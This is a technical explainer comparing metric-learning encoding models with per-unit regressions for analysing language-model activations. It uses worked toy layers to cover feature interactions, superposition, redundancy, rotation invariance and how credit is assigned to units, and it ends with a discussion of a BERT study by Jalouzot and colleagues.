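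An importance is a difference between two correlations, so researchers can compare it across models with different numbers of units. Jalouzot and colleagues use a layer's list of importances as its profile. The type of relative clause, subject ("who sees the girl") or object ("who the girl sees"), dominated the profiles of layer 14 in Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, and layer 21 in Mamba-790M, which has a quite different architecture. It had little importance in layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, another transformer. Across all 43 models, release date and model family best predicted how similar the profiles were, and architecture added little.

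### Where the weights come from

Under the simplest fitting procedure, the weights for a layer are exactly the sum of the weights for its units. Let d be the list of squared distances for all pairs, and let dᵤ be the same list computed from unit u alone. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, so d = Σ dᵤ. Let Z be the matrix that holds the squared feature differences, with one row per pair. Ridge regression without any constraint on the weights then gives

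ŵ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀd = Σᵤ (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀdᵤ = Σᵤ ŵᵤ

provided that every fit uses the same λ. The same argument covers a full W, because ΔᵀWΔ is linear in the entries of W. For the toy layer, with λ at zero, the numbers are:

| Weight | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum of units | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.013 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 1.053 | 1.053 |
| Tense | 7.853 | 9.000 | 0.000 | 16.853 | 16.853 |

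These are almost exactly the squares of the ordinary regression coefficients. Unit 1, for instance, had coefficients of 1.0 and 2.8, whose squares are 1.0 and 7.84. If a unit's activation is b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ plus a constant, the squared difference between two stimuli is

b₁²δ₁² + b₂²δ₂² + 2b₁b₂δ₁δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences in the two features with their signs kept. In a fully crossed set of stimuli, the last term is positive for as many pairs as it is negative, and it averages out. This leaves b₁² and b₂² as the weights. (The extra 0.013 in unit 1 arises because its response is not quite additive.)

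For crossed features with additive effects, a feature's weight in the layer is the sum of its squared coefficients over all units. This sum is the squared length of the feature direction, the vector by which the layer's activation shifts when the feature changes. Anyone with the separate regressions can compute it without fitting a distance model. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte similarly explain that encoding models and RSA are related because both depend on the products of activations summed over units.

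The identity fails once the fit departs from this simple procedure. For example, requiring nonnegative weights can break it when features are correlated. Suppose a layer has two units, f₁ + 2f₂ and f₁ − 2f₂, and three stimuli have feature values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The layer's weights are exactly 2 and 8. In the unconstrained fit, the unit f₁ − 2f₂ gets a weight of −1/3 for the first feature, which offsets part of the other unit's 7/3. The constraint raises that negative weight to 0 and changes the unit's other weight, so the separate fits add up to 2.33 and 7.83.

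The separate weights also may not add up to the joint weights if the researcher divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation before the separate fits but not before the joint fit. In the toy layer, the separate weights then add up to 4.46 for number and 7.54 for tense, while the joint fit gives 1.05 and 16.85. Unit 3, whose activation barely varies, now supplies most of the weight for number.

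Unsquared distances don't add up over units. "The dog sleeps" and "The dog slept" lie 3 apart on unit 1 and 3 apart on unit 2, but 4.24 apart in the layer. Ranks are even less additive, because they discard the size of each unit's changes, and that size determines how much the unit contributes to the layer's distances. The 2024 procedure therefore comes close to satisfying the identity, and satisfies it exactly whenever no weight reaches zero and the scaling is the same throughout. In the 2026 procedure, the layer's weights have no such relation to those of its units.

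### Two units that do badly alone

The separate fits can be far less accurate than the joint fit, even when the weights add up exactly. An example is a pair of noiseless units, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, where each feature is coded as +1 or −1 and each of the four combinations of values occurs once.

| Pair (f₁, f₂) | Features that differ | Unit f₁ + f₂ | Unit f₁ − f₂ | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
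| (+, +) and (−, +) | f₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (+, −) and (−, −) | f₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (+, +) and (+, −) | f₂ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (−, +) and (−, −) | f₂ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (+, +) and (−, −) | both | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (+, −) and (−, +) | both | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The last three columns contain squared distances. An ordinary regression on the features predicts each unit perfectly, so R² is 1 for both.

The distance model does much worse on the unit f₁ + f₂. The best weights are 4 and 4, which predict a squared distance of 4 when one feature differs and 8 when both do. The two pairs that differ in both features have true squared distances of 16 and 0, so each prediction is off by 8 and the squared errors total 128. The squared deviations from the mean total 149.3, so R² is 1 − 128/149.3, or 1/7. The unit f₁ − f₂ also scores 1/7. When the model is fitted to both units together, its weights are 8 and 8 and it predicts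 every squared distance exactly, so R² is 1.

The joint weights are still the sums of the separate ones. The score rises because the errors for the two units are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the distances are added. The information was already present in each unit. f₁ and f₂ change in the same direction in one of the last two pairs and in opposite directions in the other, but both pairs have the difference vector (1, 1), so even a full W gives them the same prediction. A model given signed differences could use their product to predict each unit perfectly.

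The contrast is even sharper with rank correlation. For either unit alone, the largest and smallest measured distances get the same prediction whatever W is, so the Spearman correlation is always 0 or undefined. For both units together, equal weights give a correlation of 1.

A different layer, with one unit equal to √2·f₁ and the other to √2·f₂, would have the same distances. Each of its units depends on a single feature, so the distance model fits each one perfectly by itself. When units are scored one at a time, those that respond to one feature therefore have an advantage over those that mix several, even when ordinary regression explains both kinds equally well. A gap between the joint distance model and its single-unit version can come from this loss of sign, so researchers who want to know what single units contain should also run the ordinary regressions.

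### Shared noise

A joint fit to Euclidean distances also makes no use of the residual covariance. In the earlier example, subtracting unit B from unit A removed the shared disturbance n. Euclidean distance instead squares the change in each unit and adds the squares, so n enters the distance twice, once through A and again through B, which does not respond to the feature.

If the noise is normal and the two feature values are equally common, ordinary regression explains 20% of the variance in A. A distance model fitted to A alone explains 2% of the variance in squared distances between stimuli, and adding B lowers this to 0.7%. With squared Mahalanobis distances, the model explains 74%.

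Jalouzot and colleagues mention Mahalanobis distance as an option but chose Euclidean distance because it is simple and easy to interpret. Switching to Mahalanobis distance would bring back the difficulty of estimating the residual covariance.

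## Can a joint model find feature interactions that per-unit regressions miss?

A joint model can find an interaction that per-unit regressions miss if those regressions leave out product terms, or if the effect is too weak to be statistically significant in any single unit. Otherwise, the per-unit regressions find the same interactions and also show which units carry them.

Two features interact in a unit when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In unit 1 of the toy layer, a plural subject raises the activation by 1.2 in the present tense (from 1.0 to 2.2) but by only 0.8 in the past (from 4.0 to 4.8). A regression can express this if it has an extra predictor, the product of the two features:

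activation = 1.0 + 1.2 × plural + 3.0 × past − 0.4 × plural × past

The last coefficient is the interaction. It is small here, but a unit could be active only for sentences that are both plural and past. Such a unit is conjunctive, meaning it responds to a combination of features but to none of them alone.

### Four sentences at equal distances

Take a layer with three units that carry f₁, f₂ and the product f₁·f₂, where each feature is coded as +1 or −1.

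| f₁ | f₂ | Unit for f₁ | Unit for f₂ | Product unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + | − | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| − | + | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| − | − | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two rows differ in exactly two units, by 2 in each, so every pair of stimuli has a squared distance of 8.

A full W reproduces these distances exactly. If two stimuli differ only in f₁, the predicted squared distance is w₁₁, so w₁₁ must be 8, and w₂₂ must be 8 for the same reason. If they differ in both features, the prediction is w₁₁ + w₂₂ + 2w₁₂, which must also equal 8, so w₁₂ is −4. The negative entry means that the squared distance from changing both features is smaller than the sum of the squared distances from changing each one alone.

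A diagonal W has no such entry, so its prediction for a double change is the sum of its predictions for the single changes. The least-squares fit gives each feature a weight of 16/3, which predicts 5.33 for pairs that differ in one feature and 10.67 for pairs that differ in both.

An ordinary regression on the product unit does just as well as the full W if it includes the product term, because it gives that term a coefficient of 1 and fits the unit perfectly. Without the term, its coefficients and R² are all 0. Comparing a full W with additive regressions therefore mostly tests the effect of the product term and provides little evidence about the value of pooling units. The 2026 study also has enough data to include every product term. Its 12 features form 66 pairs, so the regression would have 79 coefficients, with nearly 100 observations from the study's sentences for each.

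The off-diagonal weight is in fact a summary of the separate regressions. For two features with two values each, in a fully crossed set of stimuli, the least-squares fit to squared distances gives

w₁₂ = −4 Σᵤ cᵤ²

where cᵤ is unit u's coefficient for the product f₁·f₂. In the toy layer, only unit 1 has an interaction. Its coefficient of −0.4 becomes −0.1 when the features are coded as ±1, so w₁₂ is −0.04.

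Each diagonal weight also gains 4 Σᵤ cᵤ². In the three-unit layer, the product unit contributes half of each diagonal weight of 8. If that unit were the whole layer, both features would get a weight of 4, although neither has any effect on average. Adding the off-diagonal entry back to a diagonal weight gives the strength of the feature by itself.

### When the effect is thin

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and a researcher has 400 sentences, 100 for each combination of two features. The interaction coefficient is 0.025 in every unit, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across units. The standard error of each coefficient is then 1/√400, or 0.05, which is twice the coefficient itself.

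A researcher who tests 1,000 units and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive needs a coefficient about 4.06 standard errors from zero. The average unit's coefficient here is 0.5 standard errors from zero, so each unit has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is about 17%.

Pooling the units makes the interaction easy to detect. The researcher can divide each unit's interaction coefficient by its standard error, square the results and add them up. With no interaction, the total averages 1,000 and exceeds about 1,075 only 5% of the time. With the interaction, it averages 1,250 and exceeds about 1,075 more than 99% of the time.

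The pooled test is worse than the unit-by-unit test when only one unit has the interaction. If that unit's true coefficient is six standard errors from zero and the other 999 units' coefficients are zero, the unit-by-unit test finds the interaction about 97% of the time. The pooled total rises by only 36 on average, so the pooled test finds it about 20% of the time.

Both tests start from the same separate regressions, so the loss of power comes from judging each coefficient alone. (Real residuals are correlated across units, which makes the pooled total more variable. The researcher can find a suitable threshold by shuffling whole residual vectors across sentences, which preserves those correlations.)

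### What the off-diagonal weights leave out

Since w₁₂ is minus a sum of squares, it can't show whether the combination raises or lowers activation. It also can't show how the encoding is divided among units. For example, a four-unit layer could have one unit for each combination of values, with an activation of 2 for that combination and 0 otherwise. All pairs of combinations would again be at a squared distance of 8, so W would be the same as for the three-unit layer. Yet every unit in this layer responds to a conjunction, while the three-unit layer has a dedicated unit for each feature. Separate regressions for each unit would distinguish the two layers.

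Unlabelled variation can also look like an interaction. Suppose a layer encodes neither feature, and the squared distance between any two sentences is about 8 because their vocabulary differs. A model with no constant term again needs 8 on the diagonal of W and −4 off it. This layer differs from the three-unit layer only for pairs of sentences with the same values on both features, which coincide in the three-unit layer but have a squared distance of about 8 here. The model predicts zero for these pairs whatever W is, so they have no effect on the fitted weights. Adding a constant for any two distinct sentences would solve this.

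Fitting ranks, as the 2026 version does, also helps, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves their order unchanged. But a rank-based fit can miss a real interaction. If the product unit has half its original strength, pairs that differ in one feature have a squared distance of 5 and pairs that differ in both have 8. A diagonal W puts these in the right order and gets a perfect Spearman correlation, so a full W cannot improve the fit. At twice the original strength, the distances are 20 and 8, an order that no diagonal W with positive weights can produce. With only two features of equal strength, the rank-based fit needs the off-diagonal entry only when the interaction is stronger than the features' own effects. More features with unequal effects would put tighter limits on the weights.

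The off-diagonal entry also does not measure the overlap between two feature directions. In the additive approximation to the toy layer, a plural subject shifts the activation vector by (1.0, 0, 0.2) and the past tense shifts it by (2.8, 3.0, 0). These directions have an inner product of 2.8 and are about 48 degrees apart. The overlap adds 5.6 to the squared distance for some pairs and subtracts 5.6 for equally many others, so it cancels when the differences are unsigned and contributes nothing to the −0.04.

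Signed differences preserve it. If δ holds the differences with their signs and the code is additive, the squared distance between two stimuli is exactly δᵀWδ, where each entry of W is the inner product of two feature directions. Fitted to the toy layer, the two versions give:

| Entry of W | Unsigned differences | Signed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Tense | 16.88 | 16.85 |
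| Number with tense | −0.04 | 2.80 |

The signed version has the opposite limitation. When fitted to the three-unit layer, it gives an off-diagonal entry of 0 and weights of 16/3, just like a diagonal model. To get both quantities, a researcher could include both kinds of cross term or take the inner products and product coefficients directly from the separate regressions. The signed version also requires features with two values or a natural order, so a researcher would first have to convert a feature with many unordered values, such as verb lemma, into a set of yes-or-no features.

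### Correlated features

The cancellation fails if the features are correlated. Suppose that 100 sentences include 40 in the singular present, 40 in the plural past and 10 of each other combination. Among pairs that differ in both features, the features change in the same direction in 1,600 pairs and in opposite directions in only 100. For the additive version of the toy layer, which has no interaction, the unsigned w₁₂ becomes 2.8 × 1,500/1,700, or about 2.5. If the 40s and 10s are swapped, it becomes −2.5. Either value looks like an interaction about 60 times as large as the real one in the toy layer. The correlation can also offset a real interaction and bring the entry close to zero.

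Jalouzot and colleagues checked the balance of their 2026 sentences by correlating the features' distance matrices, and found very low values. This check is less sensitive than it looks, because for two-valued features that each split the sentences in half, the correlation between distance matrices is the square of the correlation between the features. A correlation of 0.1 between features therefore becomes 0.01 between distance matrices, but it leaves about a fifth of the overlap in the off-diagonal weight. Correlating the feature values directly is a better check for interactions.

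### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published interaction weights from an MLEM fitted to language-model activations. Jalouzot and colleagues used a diagonal W, which has no interaction weights, in the 2024 and 2025 versions of their study of the language model BERT. The November 2025 rewrite presents efficient modelling of interactions as an advantage of the method. In the 2026 comparison, each layer's W has 66 off-diagonal entries, but the results and appendices cover only the 12 single features.

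At least one of those 66 entries would be worth seeing, the one for the interaction between the type of relative clause and its position. The sentences combine each type with each position, and only an object relative at the end puts a verb just before the full stop, as in "The woman likes the girl who the queen sees." The other three combinations put a noun there. The activation vectors come from the full stop, so a layer that encodes only the preceding word would show an interaction between these two syntactic features. A unit that detected the final verb would also add to the diagonal weights of both features.

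A method that fits no distances gives better evidence that interactions exist. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied six language models using 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They averaged each word's activation vectors within each class, then split the averages into an effect of the word, an effect of the class and a remainder specific to each combination of word and class.

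This procedure treats each coordinate on its own, so it is equivalent to fitting a separate regression with product terms for every unit. The researchers combine the units only when they square the effects and add them up. Because the effects are squared, noise in the estimates biases the sum upward. In the example with 1,000 thin effects, the sum of squared coefficients would be five times too large on average. Houghton and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating each effect on two halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates, so that independent errors average out.

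At the input, the interaction made up less than 1% of the structure due to word and class. It grew with depth, to 10% to 25% for noun and verb and 5% to 9% for subject and object. For noun and verb, the interaction was larger than the effect of class, which was 4% to 8%. Unlike in the three-unit layer, the interaction shared directions with the word and class effects. These shared directions contained 11% to 24% of the noun–verb interaction, compared with at most about 6% expected by chance.

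The sentences came from ordinary text, and the interaction includes any consistent difference between a word's noun and verb uses. The noun "watch" often refers to a timepiece and the verb does not, so some of the effect probably reflects word meaning more than grammar. The researchers also removed the class direction shared by all words and trained probes to separate each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probes reached 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model tested, compared with 50% by chance. But with two classes, the interaction for a word's noun uses is by construction the opposite of the interaction for its verb uses. The probe result shows that the interaction is large compared with the variation between contexts, but it is not evidence of a second, general code for word class.

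Interactions can also arise without serving any purpose. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU unit that receives f₁ + f₂ outputs 2 when both features are +1 and 0 otherwise, so it is conjunctive. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. When the language contained no interaction, the ReLU networks still showed a detectable one in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected from false alarms alone. The interaction was very small, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks.

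*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions among features that an auxiliary network learned from a model's activations, and sorts 1,536 of these features into 73 clusters. No researcher labelled the features beforehand, so the results can't fill in the missing entries of W.

Probes can also detect interactions. With ±1 coding, f₁·f₂ is −1 when exactly one of the features is present, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two. If two features have purely additive effects, a probe that thresholds a weighted sum of units can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so accuracy above 75% on balanced data is a sign of an interaction. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes near-perfect XOR probes in LLaMA-2-13B, even for pairs of features the model has no obvious reason to combine, such as whether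 a statement starts with "Alice" or "Bob" and whether it contains "not".

The result may not be general. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a reader who combined the Alice label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR, a level that an additive code would allow. Another commenter suggests that the interactions come from interference. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, have limited capacity, so a head carrying one feature may transmit the other slightly less strongly. A probe could detect a small, consistent difference across many units, which is the kind of effect that unit-by-unit significance tests are most likely to miss.

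## If a feature is spread over many units, which units should get the credit?

The answer depends on what the credit is for. Researchers use "attribution" for at least three tasks, and a method that does one may be no help with the others. The toy layer shows how these tasks differ.

| Question | Answer for the toy layer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which features shape the population? | Tense, far more than number | A distance model, or squared per-unit coefficients added up over units |
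| Which units carry tense? | Units 1 and 2 | Per-unit regressions |
| Which units does the output depend on? | The activations alone can't settle it | Changing the units and watching the output |

A distance model has one weight for each feature or pair of features and none for any unit, so it can't show which units encode tense. Per-unit regressions can, but neither method measures how later layers use those units. If the next layer read tense from unit 2 and had zero weight on unit 1, unit 1 would still have a coefficient of 2.8. The output can also depend on a unit that carries no information about the feature, like the earlier unit B, which was useful only for cancelling noise.

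Finding out what the output depends on requires an intervention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the activations of chosen units with their averages over a dataset, then measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents".

### Units that respond to several features

Credit would be easier to assign if each unit responded to a single feature. Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of variables. The variables' effects add up in linear mixed selectivity, as in a unit whose response is f₁ + f₂, and interact in non-linear mixed selectivity. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term for the non-linear kind and describes the mixture weights as varying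 from cell to cell.

People who study artificial networks more often speak of polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated features. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, treat mixed selectivity as the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. The features may seem unrelated only because an observer has missed what they have in common. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from units generalising across related patterns.

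Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), it means that a layer represents more features than it has units, by storing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. For three equally important and equally rare features in two units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

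| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each row is one feature's direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

If only feature 1 is present, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative ones to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are recovered at half their true value. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an input with no features.

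This scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs with any feature have exactly one. When features are common, the trained networks give two of them a dimension each and drop the rest. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the table of inner products between directions the interference matrix. Here it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The off-diagonal entries grow as a network packs more features into the same units.

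Separate regressions recover all six coefficients in the triangle. The coefficients show that unit 1 carries all of feature 1 and a quarter of the squared length of each of features 2 and 3, and that unit 2 carries the other three quarters. A distance model fitted to a fully crossed set of stimuli gives each feature a weight of 1. It would give the same weights if each feature had its own unit, although it would then fit the distances better.

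In the toy networks, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, because their interference then does no harm. A balanced stimulus set that crosses the features may present such features together, in combinations that the network stores badly.

Units can be mixed without superposition. The units f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ are both mixed, but they represent only two features, in perpendicular directions. Likewise, the 12 labelled features in the 2026 comparison of language models could easily fit into a layer of several hundred units without superposition. If the layer does have superposition, the labelled features probably share units with many unlabelled ones, whose effects appear as residual variation in a regression. A unit with a clear tense coefficient and an R² of 0.05 may therefore be highly polysemantic, or it may respond to just one other feature that the researcher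 left out.

Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far the toy results carry over to real networks. The toy networks were small and were trained on synthetic data. The ones described here only had to reconstruct their input, though Elhage and colleagues also show that small networks can compute absolute values with features in superposition.

### Thin spreading and redundant copies

BERT's layers have 768 units. If a feature direction is spread evenly over all of them, each unit accounts for 1/768 of the direction's squared length, or about 0.13%. The top 10 units then account for 1.3% and the top 100 for 13%. The ranking is also arbitrary, because only estimation error puts one unit ahead of another.

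Suppose the squared signal-to-noise ratio for tense is 30 over the whole layer, with independent noise of equal variance in every unit. A threshold on the best combination of all 768 units misclassifies about 0.3% of sentences. With only the top 10 units, the ratio falls to 0.39 and the error rises to 38%. Tense explains about 1% of the variance in any single unit, so discarding units with a low R² would probably remove the entire layer.

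Significance tests have the opposite problem. With 7,700 sentences, each unit's tense coefficient would be nearly nine standard errors from zero, so all 768 units would pass. These results would be correct, since every unit carries tense, but they wouldn't narrow down which units should get the credit.

Perfectly even spreading is an extreme case. For a direction chosen at random, the top 10 units hold about 10% of the squared length and the top 100 about half. A report that 100 units account for half of a feature therefore gives no reason to think that the network has concentrated it. (Ranking the units on some of the sentences and measuring their share on the others prevents lucky errors from inflating the figure.)

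A single number can summarise the spread. If cᵤ is the feature's coefficient in unit u, the effective number of units is

(Σᵤ cᵤ²)² / Σᵤ cᵤ⁴

The effective number of units is 1 if a single unit has the whole feature and 768 if the feature is spread evenly over all units. It is about 257 for a random direction in 768 dimensions. In the toy layer, it is 2.0 for tense and 1.1 for grammatical number.

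Redundancy creates a different problem. Suppose 20 units are exact copies of one another, noise included, and each has a squared ratio of 30 for tense. Removing any one of them loses no information about tense, because the other 19 are identical to it. A researcher who tested the units by removing them one at a time would conclude that none mattered.

Removing one unit also makes almost no difference when a feature is thinly spread. Testing a unit on its own distinguishes the two cases:

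| How the layer carries tense | Error using one of these units alone | Error using all the others |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | 0.3% | 50% |
| 20 exact copies | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Even spread over 768 units | 46% | 0.3% |

The effective number of units doesn't make this distinction. It is 20 for the copies and would also be 20 for a pattern spread evenly over 20 units with independent noise, where no single unit is enough.

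When 20 units are copies of one another and all encode tense, encoding coefficients handle them well, because each unit has its own regression and every copy gets the full coefficient. In a decoder, ridge regression divides the weight equally among the copies, so each looks a twentieth as useful as it is. A distance model makes tense look more important than its information warrants, because 20 copies move the activation vector about 4.5 times as far as one does without making tense any easier to decode.

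In their study of BERT, Jalouzot and colleagues test whether coding is local or distributed by fitting the same distance model to single units and to the whole layer. They infer that the coding is local if single units do about as well as the layer, and distributed if the layer does much better. A layer of exact copies of one unit would count as local, because the distances on one copy are proportional to the distances on all of them. That is reasonable if "local" means that one unit is enough, but a reader might take it to mean that only one unit is involved.

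To find which units the output depends on, researchers can ablate them in groups. Arora and colleagues score a set of units on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when every unit outside the set is fixed at its average value, and completeness measures how much survives when the units inside the set are fixed instead. If the next layer needs only one of the 20 copies, a set with a single copy would be faithful but would fail on completeness, because the other 19 would still drive the output.

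### Rotating the activation space

Whether a feature counts as concentrated or spread out depends on the axes, and Euclidean distances contain no information about the axes. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I, and replace every activation vector y with Qy. The squared distance between stimuli i and j becomes

‖Qyᵢ − Qyⱼ‖² = (yᵢ − yⱼ)ᵀQᵀQ(yᵢ − yⱼ) = (yᵢ − yⱼ)ᵀ(yᵢ − yⱼ) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

which is what it was before. A metric-learning encoding model sees only these distances and the feature labels. Since neither has changed, the same fitting procedure from the same starting point returns the same W and the same importances. The model therefore can't name the units that carry a feature, because its output would be identical for a layer in which other units carried it.

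The per-unit coefficients do change. The activation matrix Y has one stimulus per row, so the rotation turns it into YQᵀ, and the least-squares solution becomes

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀYQᵀ = B̂Qᵀ

Each column of B̂Qᵀ is a mixture of the columns of B̂. The inner products between feature directions stay the same, because B̂Qᵀ(B̂Qᵀ)ᵀ = B̂B̂ᵀ. So the rotation preserves the directions' lengths and the angles between them, and changes only how each direction is divided among units.

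A rotation by 45° turns the two mixed units from the earlier example into selective ones:

| Coefficient | Unit f₁ + f₂ | Unit f₁ − f₂ | First unit after rotation | Second unit after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation replaces the two units with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Both original units carry both features, but each new unit carries only one. The squared coefficients for each feature add up to 2 before and after the rotation.

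A rotation can put any single feature on one axis, even one spread evenly over 768 units. A rotation can do this for several features at once only if their directions are perpendicular. In the toy layer, number and tense are about 48 degrees apart, so no rotation gives each its own unit. No rotation can do it for the triangle either, because it has three directions and only two axes.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, state that in brains, the tuning of the neurons, meaning how each one responds across stimuli, determines the distances between stimuli, but not the reverse. We can't tell from the distances whether a few selective neurons or many weakly responsive ones distinguish two stimuli. The distances do determine how well a decoder can distinguish the stimuli, if the noise is equal in all directions and the same for every stimulus. Khosla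 and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that several other popular methods for comparing networks also ignore rotations, including canonical correlation analysis and centred kernel alignment.

The result depends on using a distance that rotations preserve. Rotations can change city-block distance, which adds up the absolute changes in each unit. Switching f₁ from −1 to +1 moves the two mixed units by 2 each, a total of 4, but after the rotation only one unit moves, by 2.83. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation before computing Euclidean distances also makes the result depend on the axes. Neither choice identifies the responsible units, because the fit still adds up their contributions. Fitting the distance model to subsets of units can get closer, but the researcher needs a way to choose the subsets. Jalouzot and colleagues chose them using single-unit scores.

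### Directions or units?

Some people conclude from the rotation argument that only directions and subspaces deserve credit. This conclusion is strongest where a rotation would make no difference to what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every unit now responds differently. They call the basis of such a representation non-privileged.

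*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron in such a layer could represent any feature without changing the network's outputs. The top units for tense would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. It is better to credit the feature direction, because it rotates with the axes and still represents the same change in activations. If a feature has more than two values, the credit may go to a subspace of several directions.

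Elhage and colleagues also classify the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, as non-privileged. Jalouzot and colleagues compared hidden states across language models in 2026, and the hidden states they took from transformers come from this stream. For those activations, a method that ignores rotations might seem to lose nothing of value.

The other conclusion is that such methods throw away real information whenever the network's axes are special. The axes are special inside an MLP block because the block applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° clockwise gives (0.71, −0.71). Rotating first gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The order matters, so the surrounding weights can't in general compensate for a rotation made before the nonlinearity.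 Because the network has to compute its features one unit at a time, there is pressure during training to align features with units, although superposition pushes the other way.

Arora and colleagues looked for the units responsible for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, both among the MLP activations and among the outputs of the same blocks. The sets they found among the activations were about 100 times smaller, which they attribute to the activations' privileged basis. However, the matrix that turns activations into outputs also changes the number of coordinates, so the two differ by more than a rotation.

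*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect special axes. It proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers of one match those of the other up to a linear transformation, then their individual units must match too. As de Varda and colleagues note, the result relies on nonlinearities that act unit by unit, so it doesn't predict special axes in the residual stream. They mention that the widely used training algorithm Adam might still produce them there, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones.

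In brains, wiring is another reason to care how a feature is spread over neurons. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) observes that many geometric measures assume the next region can read the whole population, whereas real regions have a limited number of connections. A feature concentrated in a few neurons is then easier to pass on than one spread over all of them, even if the distances between population responses are the same. This matters less for a standard transformer, where the next layer's weights can reach every coordinate of the vector.

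De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to many things and still carry more information about a particular feature than a random combination of units does, so polysemantic units don't settle the question in favour of directions. They also separate two ways in which an axis can be special. It may recur in independently trained networks, which anyone can check without labelling features, or it may line up with a property that people recognise, such as sentiment. An axis could pass either test and fail the other. Both tests compare the native basis with random rotations of the same activations. Rotation preserves the distances between activations, so any difference must come from the axes.

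## What did the direct comparison on BERT find?

In February 2024, Jalouzot and colleagues made the first direct comparison between a metric-learning encoding model and its own single-unit version, applying both to the language model BERT. In every layer, the joint model fitted the layer better than the single-unit model fitted a typical unit. But in the middle and later layers, a growing number of units scored about as well as the whole layer, and the best joint fit used only a small subset of units. Jalouzot and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes some linguistic information locally and some in a distributed way, though their scores are also consistent with other conclusions.

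BERT reads a whole sentence at once, in both directions, with a special marker before the first word. It was trained partly to judge from the marker's vector whether one passage follows another, so researchers often treat that vector as a summary of the sentence. The version in the study has 12 layers of 768 units. These units are coordinates of the vector that each layer passes to the next, not MLP neurons.

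The stimuli were 522 sentences of two or three words, such as "I play" and "Which princess sang?". Nine features described them: whether the sentence is a question or a statement, the tense and frequency of the verb, and six properties of the subject (type, number, person, gender, animacy and frequency). Subject type distinguishes "He smiles" from "The boy smiles".

Jalouzot and colleagues fitted the same distance model, with a diagonal W, to each of BERT's 12 layers and each of its 9,216 units. They scored every model by R² on held-out data.

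### How the scores changed through the layers

From layer 4 onwards, the median unit's score fell and the units' scores moved closer together. Jalouzot and colleagues read this as a shift towards distributed coding. Over the same layers, the number of outlier units rose, and their scores became comparable to those of the layer models. The researchers took this as a sign that some information is local.

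An outlier here is a unit whose R² lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. This definition may explain part of the rise in outliers. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.30, a unit needs an R² above 0.60 to count. If they fall to 0.05 and 0.10, the cutoff falls to 0.175, so a unit can become an outlier without improving. The finding that the best units rival the layer models is more informative because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

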